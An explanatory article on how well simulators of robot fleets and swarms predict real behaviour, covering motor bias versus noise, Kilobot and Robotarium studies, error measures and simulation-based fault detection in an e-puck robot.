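# Sim-to-real fidelity in simulators of autonomous agent fleets

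## What a fleet simulator predicts and how its errors are measured

A fleet simulator is a computer program that predicts the behavior of a *fleet*, a group of physical agents, such as robots or vehicles, that act on their own in a shared space. When the agents are small, simple robots, researchers usually call the group a *swarm*. Engineers use fleet simulators to choose between controllers, plan warehouse traffic, or look for collisions before any real vehicle is on the road. Every fleet simulator uses a *design-time model*, the description of the agents and their surroundings that its builders wrote before the real agents ran. The simulator's predictions fail where that description leaves something out or gets it slightly wrong.

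For example, a robot might receive a command to drive one metre in a straight line. Its left motor turns slightly slower than its right, so the robot turns one degree to the left for every ten centimetres it travels. The design-time model gives both motors the same speed, so the simulator predicts a straight path. The real robot stops about nine centimetres to the left of the predicted endpoint. This error will recur each time the robot runs the command, and repeating the simulation won't reduce it.

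### Gaps in motion, in sensing and in score

A simulator combines a model of motion with a model of sensing. The model of motion takes the present situation and a command and gives the situation a moment later. The model of sensing takes a situation and gives the readings that the robot's sensors would return. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of work on moving controllers from simulation to hardware, use this division to define the *reality gap*, the difference between the simulator's model of motion and sensing and the real thing. Its main components are a dynamics gap and a perception gap:

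G_dyn = E[ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

G_perc = E[ D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) ) ]

Here s is the state, which is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, such as position, heading and speed, and a is the command, or action. T(· | s, a) is the probability distribution over next states, where the dot stands for all possible next states, and O(· | s) is the distribution over sensor readings. The labels "sim" and "real" mark the simulated and real versions of T and O. D measures how different two distributions are, and E takes the average over the states and commands that the real robot encounters.

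The survey does not specify D, and the choice affects the measured gap. If D is the distance between the two average landing points, the dynamics gap is 2 mm when the real robot drifts 2 mm to the left on every step and the simulated one never drifts. With the same D, the gap is zero when the real robot wobbles evenly to both sides and the simulator has no randomness.

The *performance gap* concerns one particular controller, the rule that turns sensor readings into commands. It is the difference between the controller's score in simulation and its score in reality:

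G_perf = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |, where J(π) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

The controller is π, and R with a step number is the reward at that step, such as points for progress or a penalty for a collision. The discount γ lies between zero and one and makes later rewards count for less. J is the expected total of the discounted rewards under that controller.

A simulator can predict a robot's score accurately even when its model of the robot is wrong. For example, a robot that pulls to the left but follows a painted line keeps correcting its course, so it may do as well on the floor as in simulation even if the model of its motors is off. Two errors can also cancel each other out. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore argue that researchers don't need to eliminate the reality gap, as long as the controller can cope with what remains. They also warn that a controller may score well in simulation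 only because it exploits the simulator's mistakes.

Engineers can't put a robot back into exactly the same state a thousand times to measure T_real, so they record the commands that a real robot received and feed them to the simulator. They then average the squared distance between the simulated and recorded states. Aljalbout and colleagues call the result offline replay error. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, recommends the same kind of replay for finding faults in the model of motion, and a comparison of sensor streams in matched states for finding faults in the model of sensing. Replay is less informative for fleets because it takes the commands from the recording and doesn't show whether the simulated robot would have chosen them.

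### Bias, random choice and missing information

The leftward pull is an *actuator bias*, a persistent error in how a motor carries out commands. *Motion noise*, by contrast, is a new random error in movement at each step, and it averages out over many steps. If the robot's one-degree error fell randomly to the left or right every ten centimetres, a typical run would end about three centimetres to one side of the line, but the average endpoint of many runs would be on it. Aljalbout and colleagues trace actuation errors to details that most simulators omit: dead zones in which a motor does not respond to small commands, play in the gears, and delay between command and torque. They add that simulators tend to represent random disturbances as simple bell-curve noise or leave them out, although real disturbances, such as changes in floor friction, are correlated in space and time.

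*Behavioural randomness* is variation in what an agent does from the same starting situation. A swarm robot's program may, for example, pick a random direction whenever the robot meets a wall. A simulator can use the right probabilities and still send its robot left when the real one goes right, because the two draw their random numbers separately. Animals and human drivers also vary in this way, but the modeller has no program to copy for them.

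A *sensing gap* is a difference between real and simulated sensor readings, including anything the simulator does not sense at all. Real sensor noise changes with temperature, lighting, motion and the surface in view, while many simulators add the same bell-curve noise to every reading. A harder problem is *hidden state*, a fact that affects an agent's behaviour but the simulator cannot observe. Battery charge is one example. Motor torque scales with battery voltage, which falls with load and varies with temperature and age, yet simulators rarely model batteries. Another example is the current step in a robot's program. Two robots at the same spot with the same heading will move differently if one is searching and the other is returning home.

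Hidden state is easy to mistake for bias or randomness in the data. A robot with a low battery falls short on every run that day, which looks like a bias. The same effect looks like randomness across a fleet with mixed charge levels.

### One path, a spread of outcomes, a fleet total

A *rollout* is one run of the simulator from a given starting situation, and the *prediction horizon* is how far ahead the simulator has to predict. Error usually grows as the simulator predicts further ahead, so some systems restart the simulation from new measurements of the real agents' positions, which is called *reinitialisation*.

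The size of a simulator's error depends on what the user wants to know. An operator who suspects a fault in one robot needs that robot's path, so a rollout that ends in the wrong corridor is wrong. A safety engineer may instead need the range of possible outcomes. The rollouts must then have the same spread as real runs, but no single rollout has to match a particular run. A warehouse manager may need only a fleet total or pattern, such as packages delivered per hour or the length of a queue, and not what each robot did.

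In *DeepFleet* (2025), Amazon Robotics tested four learned models of warehouse robots on how well they predicted the robots' paths and the share of travel time lost to congestion. The team ran each model 60 seconds forward on seven days of data from seven warehouse floors that it had kept out of training. The most accurate model for paths missed the robots' true positions by 8.68 metres on average, even after the scoring method had stretched and squeezed time to align the predicted and true paths. Its congestion error was only 3.4%. The ranking of the models also depended on the measure. The graph-floor model had a smaller path error than the robot-floor model (10.75 metres against 16.11) but a larger congestion error (14.2% against 9.6%).

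Totals are easier to predict when individual errors cancel, but errors shared across the fleet do not cancel. If every robot pulls left, so does the average robot. Errors that began independently can also become correlated when robots interact, because a robot that blocks an aisle delays everything behind it.

### Why more rollouts stop helping

Rollouts are cheap, so the usual response to an uncertain prediction is to run M of them and report the mean. Let Y be what one real robot then does, say its sideways position at the end of the run. Y varies around a mean μ_real with standard deviation σ_real. The rollouts vary around their own mean μ_sim with standard deviation σ_sim, and X̄ is the average of M of them. The error of the prediction splits up as follows:

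X̄ − Y = (μ_sim − μ_real) + (X̄ − μ_sim) − (Y − μ_real)

The difference between the two means is the bias, a fixed number. The scatter of X̄ around μ_sim and the scatter of Y around μ_real are each zero on average, and they are independent, because the simulator and the robot draw their randomness separately. When one squares the sum and takes the expectation, every cross term therefore drops out. The average of M independent rollouts has variance σ_sim²/M, which leaves

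expected squared error = bias² + σ_real² + σ_sim²/M

Weather forecasters use a more general version. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025) gives this version, which has extra terms for how forecasts and weather rise and fall together over many days. Those terms are zero for independent runs from one fixed start.

If the bias is 30 mm and the robot and simulator each have a standard deviation of 40 mm, the expected squared error with 100 rollouts is 900 + 1,600 + 16 = 2,516 mm², and its square root is about 50 mm.

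| Rollouts averaged | Root error, 30 mm bias | Root error, no bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0 mm | 56.6 mm |
| 10 | 51.6 mm | 42.0 mm |
| 100 | 50.2 mm | 40.2 mm |
| unlimited | 50.0 mm | 40.0 mm |

The first ten rollouts are worth running, but the next ninety reduce the error by less than 1.5 mm, and no number of them brings it below 50 mm. Calibrating the motors removes the bias and lowers the error to about 40 mm, where it stays. The rollouts then predict the robot's average behaviour almost exactly, but each real run differs from that average. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) make the same point about simulated cars in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies. Repetition reduces sampling uncertainty but not systematic modelling errors.

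The remaining standard deviation of 40 mm could also come from a robot that passes an obstacle 40 mm to the left or 40 mm to the right with equal probability, rather than from a bell curve. The mean of its rollouts runs through the obstacle and is wrong by 40 mm every time. Here a prediction that lists both routes with their probabilities is far more useful than the mean.

To get its error below 40 mm, the simulator needs information about the particular run. Suppose differences in battery charge account for 1,200 of the 1,600 mm² of real variance. A simulator that receives the charge reading and models its effect correctly can reach an error of √400, or 20 mm.

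A common test of the predicted spread compares the squared error of the mean with the variance among the rollouts, which should agree apart from a small correction for M. Dirkson and Buehner show that a biased forecast passes this test if its spread is too wide by the right amount. In the example, a simulator with the 30 mm bias and a standard deviation of 50 mm instead of 40 mm passes, since 50² = 40² + 30². So an engineer who increases the simulated noise until the real runs fall inside the scatter may only be hiding the bias from a motor that pulls left. Dirkson and Buehner propose checking the mean, the variance and the correlations separately.

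### Where the term comes from

The phrase "reality gap" goes back to evolutionary robotics, in which researchers evolve robot controllers by artificial selection, mostly in simulation. In *Noise and the reality gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) evolved controllers for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across. They simulated it with no noise, with the noise they had measured on the robot, and with double that noise. They then scored out of ten, by their own judgement, how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulation, and averaged the scores over five controllers. The match was closest with the measured noise, which averaged 8.0 for avoiding obstacles and 7.8 for seeking a light, compared with 6.2 and 5.6 for no noise and 6.8 and 5.4 for double noise. Without noise, evolution produced a controller that circled the simulated arena by turning exactly ninety degrees each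 time, but the real robot never turned exactly ninety degrees, and it hit things. With double noise, evolution produced a light-seeking controller that needed the extra noise to lift its sensor readings over a threshold, and the real robot jittered from side to side.

Later work mostly used wider variation. In domain randomisation, engineers train a controller across many simulated masses, delays and noise levels. Aljalbout and colleagues list champion-level drone racing among the method's results. Too much noise is still a concern, and *Physical AI* warns that very broad ranges produce overcautious controllers. It favours moderate variation around a well-chosen value.

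### Fidelity for a purpose

Lambertenghi and colleagues define *fidelity* as how accurately a model represents selected properties of the real system. By that definition, the same simulator can have high fidelity for motion and low fidelity for cameras. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who test driving systems, at nine companies in six countries, and found that they judge fidelity by purpose rather than by an absolute standard. A simulator that is adequate for testing how a car plans its route may be unsuitable for testing its perception or the timing of its hardware. The sample is small, and the researchers reached seven of the nine through people they already knew, so these views may not represent the wider industry.

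*Software Engineering for Robotics* (Le Goues, Elbaum and colleagues, 2024), a report on a 2023 workshop, had already described fidelity before the interviews as varying with the objective, the accuracy required and the cost. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) applies this idea to the certification of learned simulators, where the assessor has to establish that fidelity is sufficient for a declared use.

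In the experiments of *SimFusion* (2026), driving simulators that replaced simulated sensors with exact positions, or detailed physics with simple equations of motion, ran 1.8 to 4 times faster than detailed ones. However, the lower fidelity could change the verdict on whether a scenario was safe. Lambertenghi and colleagues call this false confidence when a simulator is gentler than reality and a real failure goes unnoticed, and a false alarm when a simulated failure never happens on the road. They say a small timing error can flip a verdict near a braking threshold, while a clear improvement in image quality may not change how the car drives.

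A simulator that predicts more accurately does not always serve its purpose better. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), every fine-tuned copy of a simulator for the walking robot ANYmal D predicted more accurately than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but most trained worse controllers. The controllers that failed went 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than the original authors' controller. Accuracy on recorded commands doesn't show how accurate a simulator is that far from its training data.

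## Motor bias in Kilobots, and what position tracking corrects

The Kilobot is a round robot, 3.3 cm across, that moves by vibrating. *Kilobot* (Rubenstein, Ahler and colleagues, 2013) presented it as a way to test swarm programs on hundreds or thousands of robots instead of a few dozen. The parts cost about $14 per robot, with most of the savings coming from the drive and the sensors. The robot has three rigid legs and two coin-shaped vibration motors instead of wheels. When a motor runs, the legs rapidly alternate between sticking to the table and slipping, which pushes that side of the robot forward. One motor alone turns the robot at about 45 degrees per second, and both together drive it forward at about 1 cm/s.

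A Kilobot has no odometry, so it cannot measure how far it has moved or turned. A robot with wheel encoders can count wheel turns and detect that one side is lagging, but a Kilobot that veers left has no such signal. When Rubenstein's team programmed a lone Kilobot to drive in a circle, it could not hold the path. It held the path once a stationary neighbour marked the centre, because Kilobots use infrared signal strength to estimate their distance from one another.

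### What calibration left over in 120 robots

No two Kilobots move alike, because small differences in how the motors sit and the legs bend change how each robot slips. Users calibrate each robot by adjusting its motor settings until it drives roughly straight, and they may have to recalibrate it on a different surface. To model the Kilobot in ARGoS, a simulator of robot swarms, Pinciroli, Talamali and colleagues measured the error that remains after calibration (*Simulating Kilobots within ARGoS*, 2018).

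The team had calibrated 60 Kilobots by hand and another 60 with an automatic system that watches the robots through overhead cameras. It told all 120 to drive straight for one minute, six at a time, and recorded their paths. The two methods of calibration gave no remarkable difference. The model that the team fitted has one equation for each side of the robot:

v̂ᵢ = fᵢ (vᵢ + bᵢ)

Here i stands for left or right, vᵢ is the commanded speed of that side and v̂ᵢ is its actual speed. The simulator draws the actuator bias bᵢ once for each robot at the start of an experiment, and it draws the motion noise factor fᵢ afresh at every time step. Both come from normal distributions.

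To estimate the bias, the researchers cut each run into six ten-second segments. They used the robot's displacement in each segment to calculate how fast its two sides must have moved, then subtracted the commanded speed. They ignored the noise in this step by setting f to 1, then averaged the six results. Across the 120 robots, the bias had a mean of 0.015 mm/s and a standard deviation of 1.86 mm/s.

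The mean is almost zero, so the calibrated robots had almost no error in common. The standard deviation is nearly a fifth of the commanded speed of 10 mm/s. In the ARGoS model, a robot turns at 45 degrees per second when one side moves at 20 mm/s and the other stands still, so each 1 mm/s of difference between the sides adds 2.25 degrees per second. If the left and right biases are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 mm/s. A difference of that size turns the robot by about 6 degrees (0.1 radians) per second, so it drives a full circle in about a minute when commanded to go straight.

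Pinciroli and colleagues then compared 600 simulated robots with the 120 real ones by their *mean square displacement*, the squared distance from the starting point, averaged over the robots. Without bias or noise, every simulated robot drove 0.6 metres in one minute, for a mean square displacement of 0.36 m². The real robots ended closer to where they started because their paths curved. With the measured bias and the default noise, the simulated displacement closely followed the real one for the whole minute.

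The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the bias distribution came from the same 120 robots driving straight for a minute. The comparison therefore mainly shows that the model can reproduce the data it was built from. Mean square displacement also doesn't depend on direction, so the result would have been the same if every robot that pulled left had pulled right, and vice versa.

### Fifty robots in a crowd

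A second experiment tested the model on collisions, which it had not been fitted to. Kilobots collide often because they cannot reliably avoid one another. To cause as many collisions as possible, Pinciroli's team placed 50 robots in tight concentric rings, all facing the centre. Each robot then drove forward for about ten seconds, turned left or right at random for up to four seconds, and repeated this for three minutes. The team ran the experiment 19 times with real robots and 100 times in each of two simulators, ARGoS and Kilombo. The mean square displacement in ARGoS agreed well with that of the real robots, but the displacement in Kilombo did not.

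Jansson, Hartley and colleagues (2016) built their simulator, *Kilombo*, for speed. Its robots move forward at a constant speed and turn at a constant rate. When two robots overlap, the program pushes them apart by equal amounts along the line between their centres, with no energy lost to friction. The only random errors are lost messages and errors in the distances robots measure to one another. ARGoS, by contrast, uses a physics engine that computes the forces between bodies, and can also represent a box too heavy for one Kilobot to push.

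Pinciroli and colleagues attribute Kilombo's failure to its treatment of collisions. That is plausible, but the Kilombo model also has no motor bias, and the experiment does not separate the two causes. A robot that veers 6 degrees per second to one side when it should go straight is 60 degrees off course after ten seconds, and this alone would change how fast a crowd spreads out.

Two years earlier, Kilombo had passed tests in which Jansson's team compared real and simulated robots as one robot circled a stationary neighbour or followed the edge of a stationary group. The match improved when the team added realistic errors to the simulation, a 20% loss of messages and a 2 mm standard deviation in measured distance. In both tasks, however, the moving robot corrects its course after every distance reading, so a motor bias hardly shows in its path. The robots in the crowd made no such corrections.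 Jansson's team had warned that it is hard to predict how far small errors will spread through a group of interacting robots, and considered a trial on the real swarm necessary.

The more detailed physics in ARGoS makes it slower. Kilombo simulated 1,000 robots 100 times faster than real time on a desktop computer. ARGoS took 20 to 27 seconds to simulate the same number for one minute, which is two to three times faster than real time. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different programs and machines.

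Newer swarm simulators don't always come with a comparable measurement of motion. The Pogobot is a 6 cm swarm robot that moves on either wheels or vibrating brushes. In *Pogosim*, Cazenille, Macabre and Bredeche (2025) describe a simulator for it that runs the same code as the real robot and includes motor bias and noise. They fitted its model of message loss to experiments with real Pogobots, and the fit explains 91% of the variance in how often messages arrive. They report no such fit for motion, and an example configuration in the paper sets the noise in forward speed and turning to zero, so a user who copies it gets robots that drive perfectly straight.

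### A bias that belongs to the robot

The 2018 measurements came from one minute of driving per robot, so they could not show whether a robot that pulled left would do so again. Raoufi, Romanczuk and Hamann (2023), in *Individuality in Swarm Robots with the Case Study of Kilobots*, ran each robot repeatedly, again with the command to drive straight. Some robots curved left in run after run and others right, and a robot's own runs varied less, on average, than those of the fleet as a whole.

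Raoufi and colleagues compared two models of the turning rate θ̇ of robot i, where N(mean, variance) is a bell curve:

θ̇ᵢ ~ N(μ, σ²), with one mean and variance for the whole fleet

θ̇ᵢ ~ N(μᵢ, σᵢ²), with a separate mean and variance for each robot

The fleet-wide model had a mean close to zero and a large variance when fitted to the real robots. Its simulated paths wandered from side to side, whereas each real path curved steadily in one direction. Increasing the variance did not help, because more noise makes a path more ragged but does not make it curve steadily. When the researchers gave each simulated robot its own constant difference between the motors, the simulated paths curved like the real ones.

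One Kilobot's motor calibration also degraded over eight runs. The robot drove fairly straight in the first run and veered left in the later ones. Raoufi and colleagues present this as an indication, not a full study, and list ageing parts, damage and changes in the energy source as possible causes. One robot is too small a sample to tell how quickly others drift.

Kilobots also differ in their light sensors and clocks. When the team placed 12 of them, one after another, under a projector and changed the brightness from black to white, their sensors gave persistently different readings for the same light. Robots that decide by comparing their readings with the same threshold would therefore disagree. The team also programmed 49 Kilobots to switch between a red and a blue light every 30 pulses of their internal clocks, roughly once a second. A broadcast message started them together, and they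 exchanged no messages afterwards. Because their clocks ran at slightly different rates, the robots drifted out of sync until about half the lights were red and half blue. A simulator that gives every robot the same clock would not reproduce this drift.

A simulator that omits these differences can underestimate how well the robots will do. Raoufi and colleagues simulated 100 robots with different turning biases, each seeking a light 100 times. When the program chose left and right turns with equal probability, robots with a moderate bias ended closer to the light, on average, than robots with none. When the program always turned right, robots that pulled right did best. In a different task, where 200 simulated robots explored an enclosed area at random, unbiased robots did best.

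### How far off course after a minute

The difference between bias and noise matters more the longer a robot drives. Suppose that a robot moves at speed v and has a constant turning bias b, now measured in radians per second. After t seconds its heading is off by bt. While that angle is small, the robot's sideways speed is its forward speed times the angle, or vbt. Adding up the sideways speed from the start to time t gives

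sideways error from bias = vbt² / 2

Heading noise σ consists of small random turns that are independent of one another. After t seconds they have given the heading a standard deviation of σ√t, which is why σ has the unit radians per square root of a second. A small turn at time s changes the endpoint by the size of the turn times the distance still to go, v(t − s). Because the turns are independent, the variances of these contributions add up:

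variance = v²σ² ∫₀ᵗ (t − s)² ds = v²σ²t³ / 3

sideways error from noise = vσt^1.5 / √3

The second error is a standard deviation because the noise may push the robot to either side. Illustrative values are v = 10 mm/s, b = 0.01 rad/s and σ = 0.02 rad/√s. This bias is about a tenth of what the 2018 measurements imply for a typical calibrated Kilobot.

| Time driven | Sideways error from bias | Sideways error from noise |
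|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.05 mm | 0.12 mm |
| 5 s | 1.3 mm | 1.3 mm |
| 10 s | 5 mm | 3.7 mm |
| 30 s | 45 mm | 19 mm |
| 60 s | 180 mm | 54 mm |

The noise dominates at first, and the bias overtakes it after 4σ²/(3b²) seconds, which is 5.3 seconds here. Doubling the bias would cut this time to a quarter. An engineer who compares the robot with the simulator over only two or three seconds will therefore see mostly noise, and may conclude that the motors need no correction.

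The small-angle formula is still accurate after a minute, when the heading is off by 0.6 radians and the exact sideways error is 175 mm. It fails for larger biases. A robot with a bias of 0.1 rad/s drives in a circle with a radius of 10 cm, so it never gets more than 20 cm to the side.

### The right spread and the wrong robot

Suppose half the robots in a fleet have a bias of 0.01 rad/s to the left and half have the same bias to the right. A simulator draws each robot's bias from this distribution, as ARGoS does from its own distribution. After a minute, the simulated endpoints will be spread like the real ones. But the bias of simulated robot 17 is drawn independently of the real robot 17's bias, so half the time it has the wrong sign, and the simulated robot ends 180 mm to one side while the real one ends 180 mm to the other. Averaging many rollouts with fresh draws produces a straight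 path, which misses every real robot's endpoint by about 180 mm.

The spread of the fleet has two sources:

fleet variance = variance between the robots' average endpoints + average variance within one robot

With the values above, this is 180² + 54², or about 35,300 mm². Knowing each robot's bias would remove the first term, which is 92% of the total. Someone who sees only the pooled endpoints would take all of it for chance. Raoufi and colleagues make this point about the fleet-wide model, which treats differences that a modeller could measure as unpredictable.

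A modeller could also leave out the bias and increase the noise to compensate, but the spread would be right at only one prediction horizon, because the errors from noise and bias grow at different rates. Matching the spread after a minute takes a σ of about 0.07 rad/√s if the noise has to replace the bias entirely. With that σ, the simulator would predict a spread of 13 mm after ten seconds, when the bias has actually moved the robots by 5 mm.

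For some purposes, it is enough to draw each simulated robot's motor bias at random from the right distribution. The robots' average distance from the start does not depend on which robot has which bias, as long as they don't interact. A designer who wants a controller to work on any robot may prefer random draws. *Collective Bayesian Decision-Making in a Swarm of Miniaturized Robots for Surface Inspection* (Siemensma, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) gave its simulated robots random motor offsets to recreate the mechanical differences between real ones. But predicting where a particular robot will be requires measuring that robot.

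Such a measurement is simple if a camera can tell the robots apart. The robot is commanded to drive straight for T seconds, and its change of heading divided by T is an estimate of b. Noise gives this estimate an uncertainty of σ/√T, or 0.0026 rad/s for a one-minute run. In the simulator, an error of that size grows into 46 mm of sideways error over the next minute. Combined with 54 mm from fresh noise, this puts the prediction off by about 71 mm instead of 188 mm. Ten calibration runs would reduce the total to about 56 mm, nearly all of it from fresh noise.

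This calculation assumes that the bias is constant, but Raoufi's eight runs give reason to doubt this. If the bias changes by 0.005 rad/s between the calibration and the experiment, the change alone adds 90 mm after a minute. Each robot's calibration therefore has to be repeated, and a large change between measurements may indicate a fault, such as a slowed wheel.

### Closing the loop with a camera

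Engineers can correct the effect of the bias while the robot drives, instead of predicting it. The Robotarium is a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology where researchers elsewhere can run their programs on real robots over the internet. *The Robotarium* (Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues, 2016) describes the laboratory's first version, which had up to 20 small two-wheeled robots on a table of 130 by 90 cm. An overhead camera located the robots about 30 times a second, and a central computer used the positions to choose their next speeds.

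With this feedback, a constant bias no longer produces a growing error. Let y be the robot's sideways distance from its line and θ its heading relative to that line. A simple controller turns the robot back in proportion to both, with strengths k₁ and k₂:

θ̇ = b − k₁θ − k₂y

The robot settles where it drives parallel to the line and the correction cancels the bias, so θ = 0 and y = b/k₂. If the controller turns the robot by 0.005 rad/s for each millimetre of sideways error, a bias of 0.01 rad/s leaves the robot 2 mm from the line, whereas the uncorrected robot was 180 mm away after a minute. The controller works without a measurement of b, and if the bias drifts, the robot settles at a slightly different distance.

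Pickem and colleagues also corrected the simulator. Using 30,000 recorded data points, they estimated that the robots moved at 0.8645 and 0.8119 times the speed an ideal model predicts along the table's two axes, and turned at only 0.4640 times the predicted rate. The simulator multiplies its predictions by the same three numbers for every robot. This cannot represent a robot that veers when the program commands no turn, because the predicted turning rate is then zero and stays zero when multiplied. The camera and the controller have to handle that error instead.

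The team tested the corrected simulator by driving a robot through a series of waypoints, both on the table and in simulation. The average error was 5.2 mm. A Kilobot without feedback would miss by far more, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tracking, because the Robotarium's robots had stepper motors, which turn in small fixed steps. Even without a camera, those robots would probably have driven straighter than Kilobots.

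Position tracking can also correct the prediction instead of the robot, which is called reinitialisation. This only works well if the camera measures heading as well as position. If the simulation of the biased robot restarts every five seconds with the correct position and heading, it is off by about 1 mm at the end of each interval. If it restarts with the correct position but keeps its own heading, the heading error continues to grow. After a minute, the simulated robot points 0.6 radians away from the real one, and the two drift about 27 mm apart sideways in the last five seconds.

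### An error measure that ignores lateness

The figure of 5.2 mm depends on how Pickem and colleagues defined the error:

E = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ min_τ ‖ x_sim(τ) − x(t) ‖ dt

Here x(t) is the real robot's position at time t, T is the length of the run, and x_sim(τ) is the simulated position at time τ. For each real position, the formula finds the distance to the nearest point that the simulated robot reached at any time τ from 0 to T, and it averages those distances.

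Suppose the simulated robot drives a one-metre line at 0.1 m/s and arrives after ten seconds, while the real robot drives the same line at half that speed. After ten seconds the real robot has covered half a metre, but every position it passed through lies on the simulated path, so E is zero. Replacing τ with t and leaving out the minimum would compare positions at the same moment, and gives an average error of 25 cm. E would also be zero if the real robot stopped halfway, or drove the line from the far end to the start. The path score in *DeepFleet* also adjusts for timing, but it keeps the positions in order, so it would penalise a robot that started at the far end.

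Ignoring time may be reasonable for a single robot that only has to trace a shape, but in a fleet, timing affects which robots meet. Two robots whose paths cross may pass safely in simulation because one reaches the crossing two seconds before the other. If the first is two seconds late in reality, they arrive together. E is still zero for both, because each followed its simulated path exactly. The 2016 result therefore shows that a tracked robot can follow the predicted shape closely, but not whether it reached each point at the right time.

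Later work on the Robotarium did test groups of robots. In the main experiment of *JaxRobotarium*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained controllers entirely in simulation and tested them in 160 runs on the real robots, across eight tasks. The simulated and real scores were close in most tasks. When robots had to find and tag fixed landmarks, for instance, the two scores differed by at most 0.4 landmarks on average, out of about five, for each of the four controllers.

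The results were very different when the robots had to chase a moving prey, which was a robot running a fixed program. One controller made 4.4 tags per run in simulation and 1.4 in reality, while another made 0.4 in simulation and 3.6 in reality. Each average comes from five runs and is uncertain by up to 1.7 tags, so the exact size of the gap is unclear. Jain and colleagues watched the runs and found that a small change in a robot's position could make the prey react differently, after which the real and simulated runs had little in common. Tracking kept each robot close to where its controller directed it, but by then the controller was responding to a different situation from the simulated one. They conclude that accurate simulation of single robots does not guarantee accurate simulation of several together.

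Another gap between the Robotarium's simulator and the real system comes from their software. Both change a robot's command when a collision is imminent, but they compute the safe command with different numerical solvers. The solvers can produce different commands in the same situation, and a camera does not prevent this.

### Power draw as another individual bias

An overhead camera measures position, but robots also differ in ways it cannot detect. Abdelmeguid and Hasan (2026), in *Data-Driven Autoregressive Power Prediction for GTernal Robots in the Robotarium*, studied the power consumption of the laboratory's newer robots, which determines how long their batteries last. They recorded one robot driving for 26.5 minutes and trained a small neural network to predict its power draw from the commanded speeds and the last five power readings.

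A model that received only speeds and their changes explained 16% of the variance in power, and adding the previous power reading raised this to 90%. Abdelmeguid and Hasan attribute the improvement to hidden states that persist between readings, such as motor temperature and bursts of wireless communication. Part of it may come from the recording method. The meter took ten new readings a second while the log stored thirty, so about two in every three entries repeated the one before. With that much repetition, the reported correlation of 0.95 between successive entries corresponds to about 0.85 between new readings.

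The researchers then used the network, without retraining it, on seven robots that drove at random and avoided one another. It still explained 87% of the variance on average, but its mean error was 70.7 mW, compared with 31.5 mW on a held-out run by the training robot. Four of the seven robots consistently drew more power than the training robot. The error in total energy was below 2.3% for every robot and below 0.1% for four of them.

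The power readings correct this model as the camera corrects the steering. Each new reading shows how much power the particular robot is drawing, so the model can follow a robot that draws more than others without having learned anything about it. A simulator has no such readings, so the network has to use its own earlier predictions as inputs, and Abdelmeguid and Hasan report no separate test of it in that mode. If a simulator built on one robot's data puts another's draw 70 mW too low, about 2% of the average, the error accumulates for as long as the robot runs, and the simulated battery outlasts the real one.

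## Forecasting one robot's path to detect a fault

A robot can stray from its simulated path because the simulator is inaccurate or because the robot is faulty. If the simulator predicts healthy robots well, a large enough gap between the predicted and actual positions suggests a fault. Millard, Timmis and Winfield (2014), in *Run-time Detection of Faults in Autonomous Mobile Robots*, tested this idea on a physical robot. Their simulator ran a copy of the robot's controller and predicted where a healthy robot would be several seconds later. If the real robot was too far from that point, the system classified it as faulty.

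The work was a first step towards swarms in which robots check one another. Bjerknes and Winfield had shown that partly failed robots, especially those with motor faults, can do more harm than robots that fail completely, and that adding robots makes the swarm less reliable. Their findings challenged the long-held assumption that a swarm could tolerate the failure of a few members. A simple speed monitor detects motor faults poorly because a robot may stop for a good reason, but a copy of the controller shows whether it should have stopped.

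### One e-puck in an 800 mm arena

Millard's team used one e-puck, a small research robot with two stepper motors and eight infrared sensors, in an empty circular arena 800 mm across. The controller multiplied the sensor readings by fixed weights to set the two wheel speeds. It ignored weak readings, so the robot drove straight at 2.6 cm/s until it came close to the wall. To create a fault, the team permanently slowed the left wheel, which made the robot veer gently left. They chose this fault because it is harder to detect than a dead motor.

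The minimal two-dimensional simulator treated the e-puck as a circle, moved it in 10-millisecond steps using wheel speeds measured on the real robot, and ran a direct translation of the real controller. A motion-capture system tracked the real robot and guided it back to the same starting position and heading before each run.

The robot made 15 runs of 20 seconds while healthy and 15 with the slow wheel. The team simulated 100 runs of a healthy robot from the same start. For each moment, they averaged the simulated positions and drew a circle of fixed radius around the mean. They counted the real robot as faulty if it was outside the circle.

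### Why the forecast failed at the wall

At first the detector missed every faulty run, because the slow wheel had not yet taken the robot far from the healthy path. After seven seconds it caught all of them, with no false alarms. The simulator predicted straight driving accurately because stepper motors move precisely and the controller was ignoring its sensors. In the same task without a wall, the detector kept catching every faulty run and raised no false alarms for the full 20 seconds.

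With the wall in place, the healthy robot sensed it after about nine seconds, or 23 cm of driving, and turned away. Its new path crossed the faulty robot's, so the detector briefly missed some faulty runs. More seriously, healthy robots began to leave the circle, and false alarms increased.

The cause was the simulated infrared sensor, which responded only to distance from the wall. A real infrared sensor sends out light and measures how much comes back, which also depends on the angle at which the beam hits the wall and how much light the wall reflects. The simulated sensor used readings recorded from the real robot, with some random noise added. The simulated robot therefore turned away from the wall differently from the real one, and the two moved further apart as they drove on. Averaging 100 rollouts could not remove this error because every rollout shared it. The team had deliberately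 kept the sensor model simple to see how an imprecise simulation would affect the detector.

### Restarting every 5, 10 or 15 seconds

A detector in service monitors one robot, which may be anywhere in the arena, and has no set of 15 repeat runs to compare. Millard and colleagues therefore started the simulation from the robot's tracked position and heading, ran it for a fixed period, compared the predicted endpoint with the robot's actual position, and then reinitialised the simulation.

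In a test with a ten-second period, the team slowed the wheel after 60 seconds. Before the slowdown, the distance between the real and predicted endpoints was small on open floor but rose sharply whenever a period included a turn at the wall. The distance was greatest when a period began just as the robot sensed the wall, because the two paths then had almost ten seconds to diverge. A threshold of 40 mm would have caught the fault, but these peaks would have set off many false alarms. The team smoothed the peaks with a moving average, which also delays real alarms and can hide an intermittent fault.

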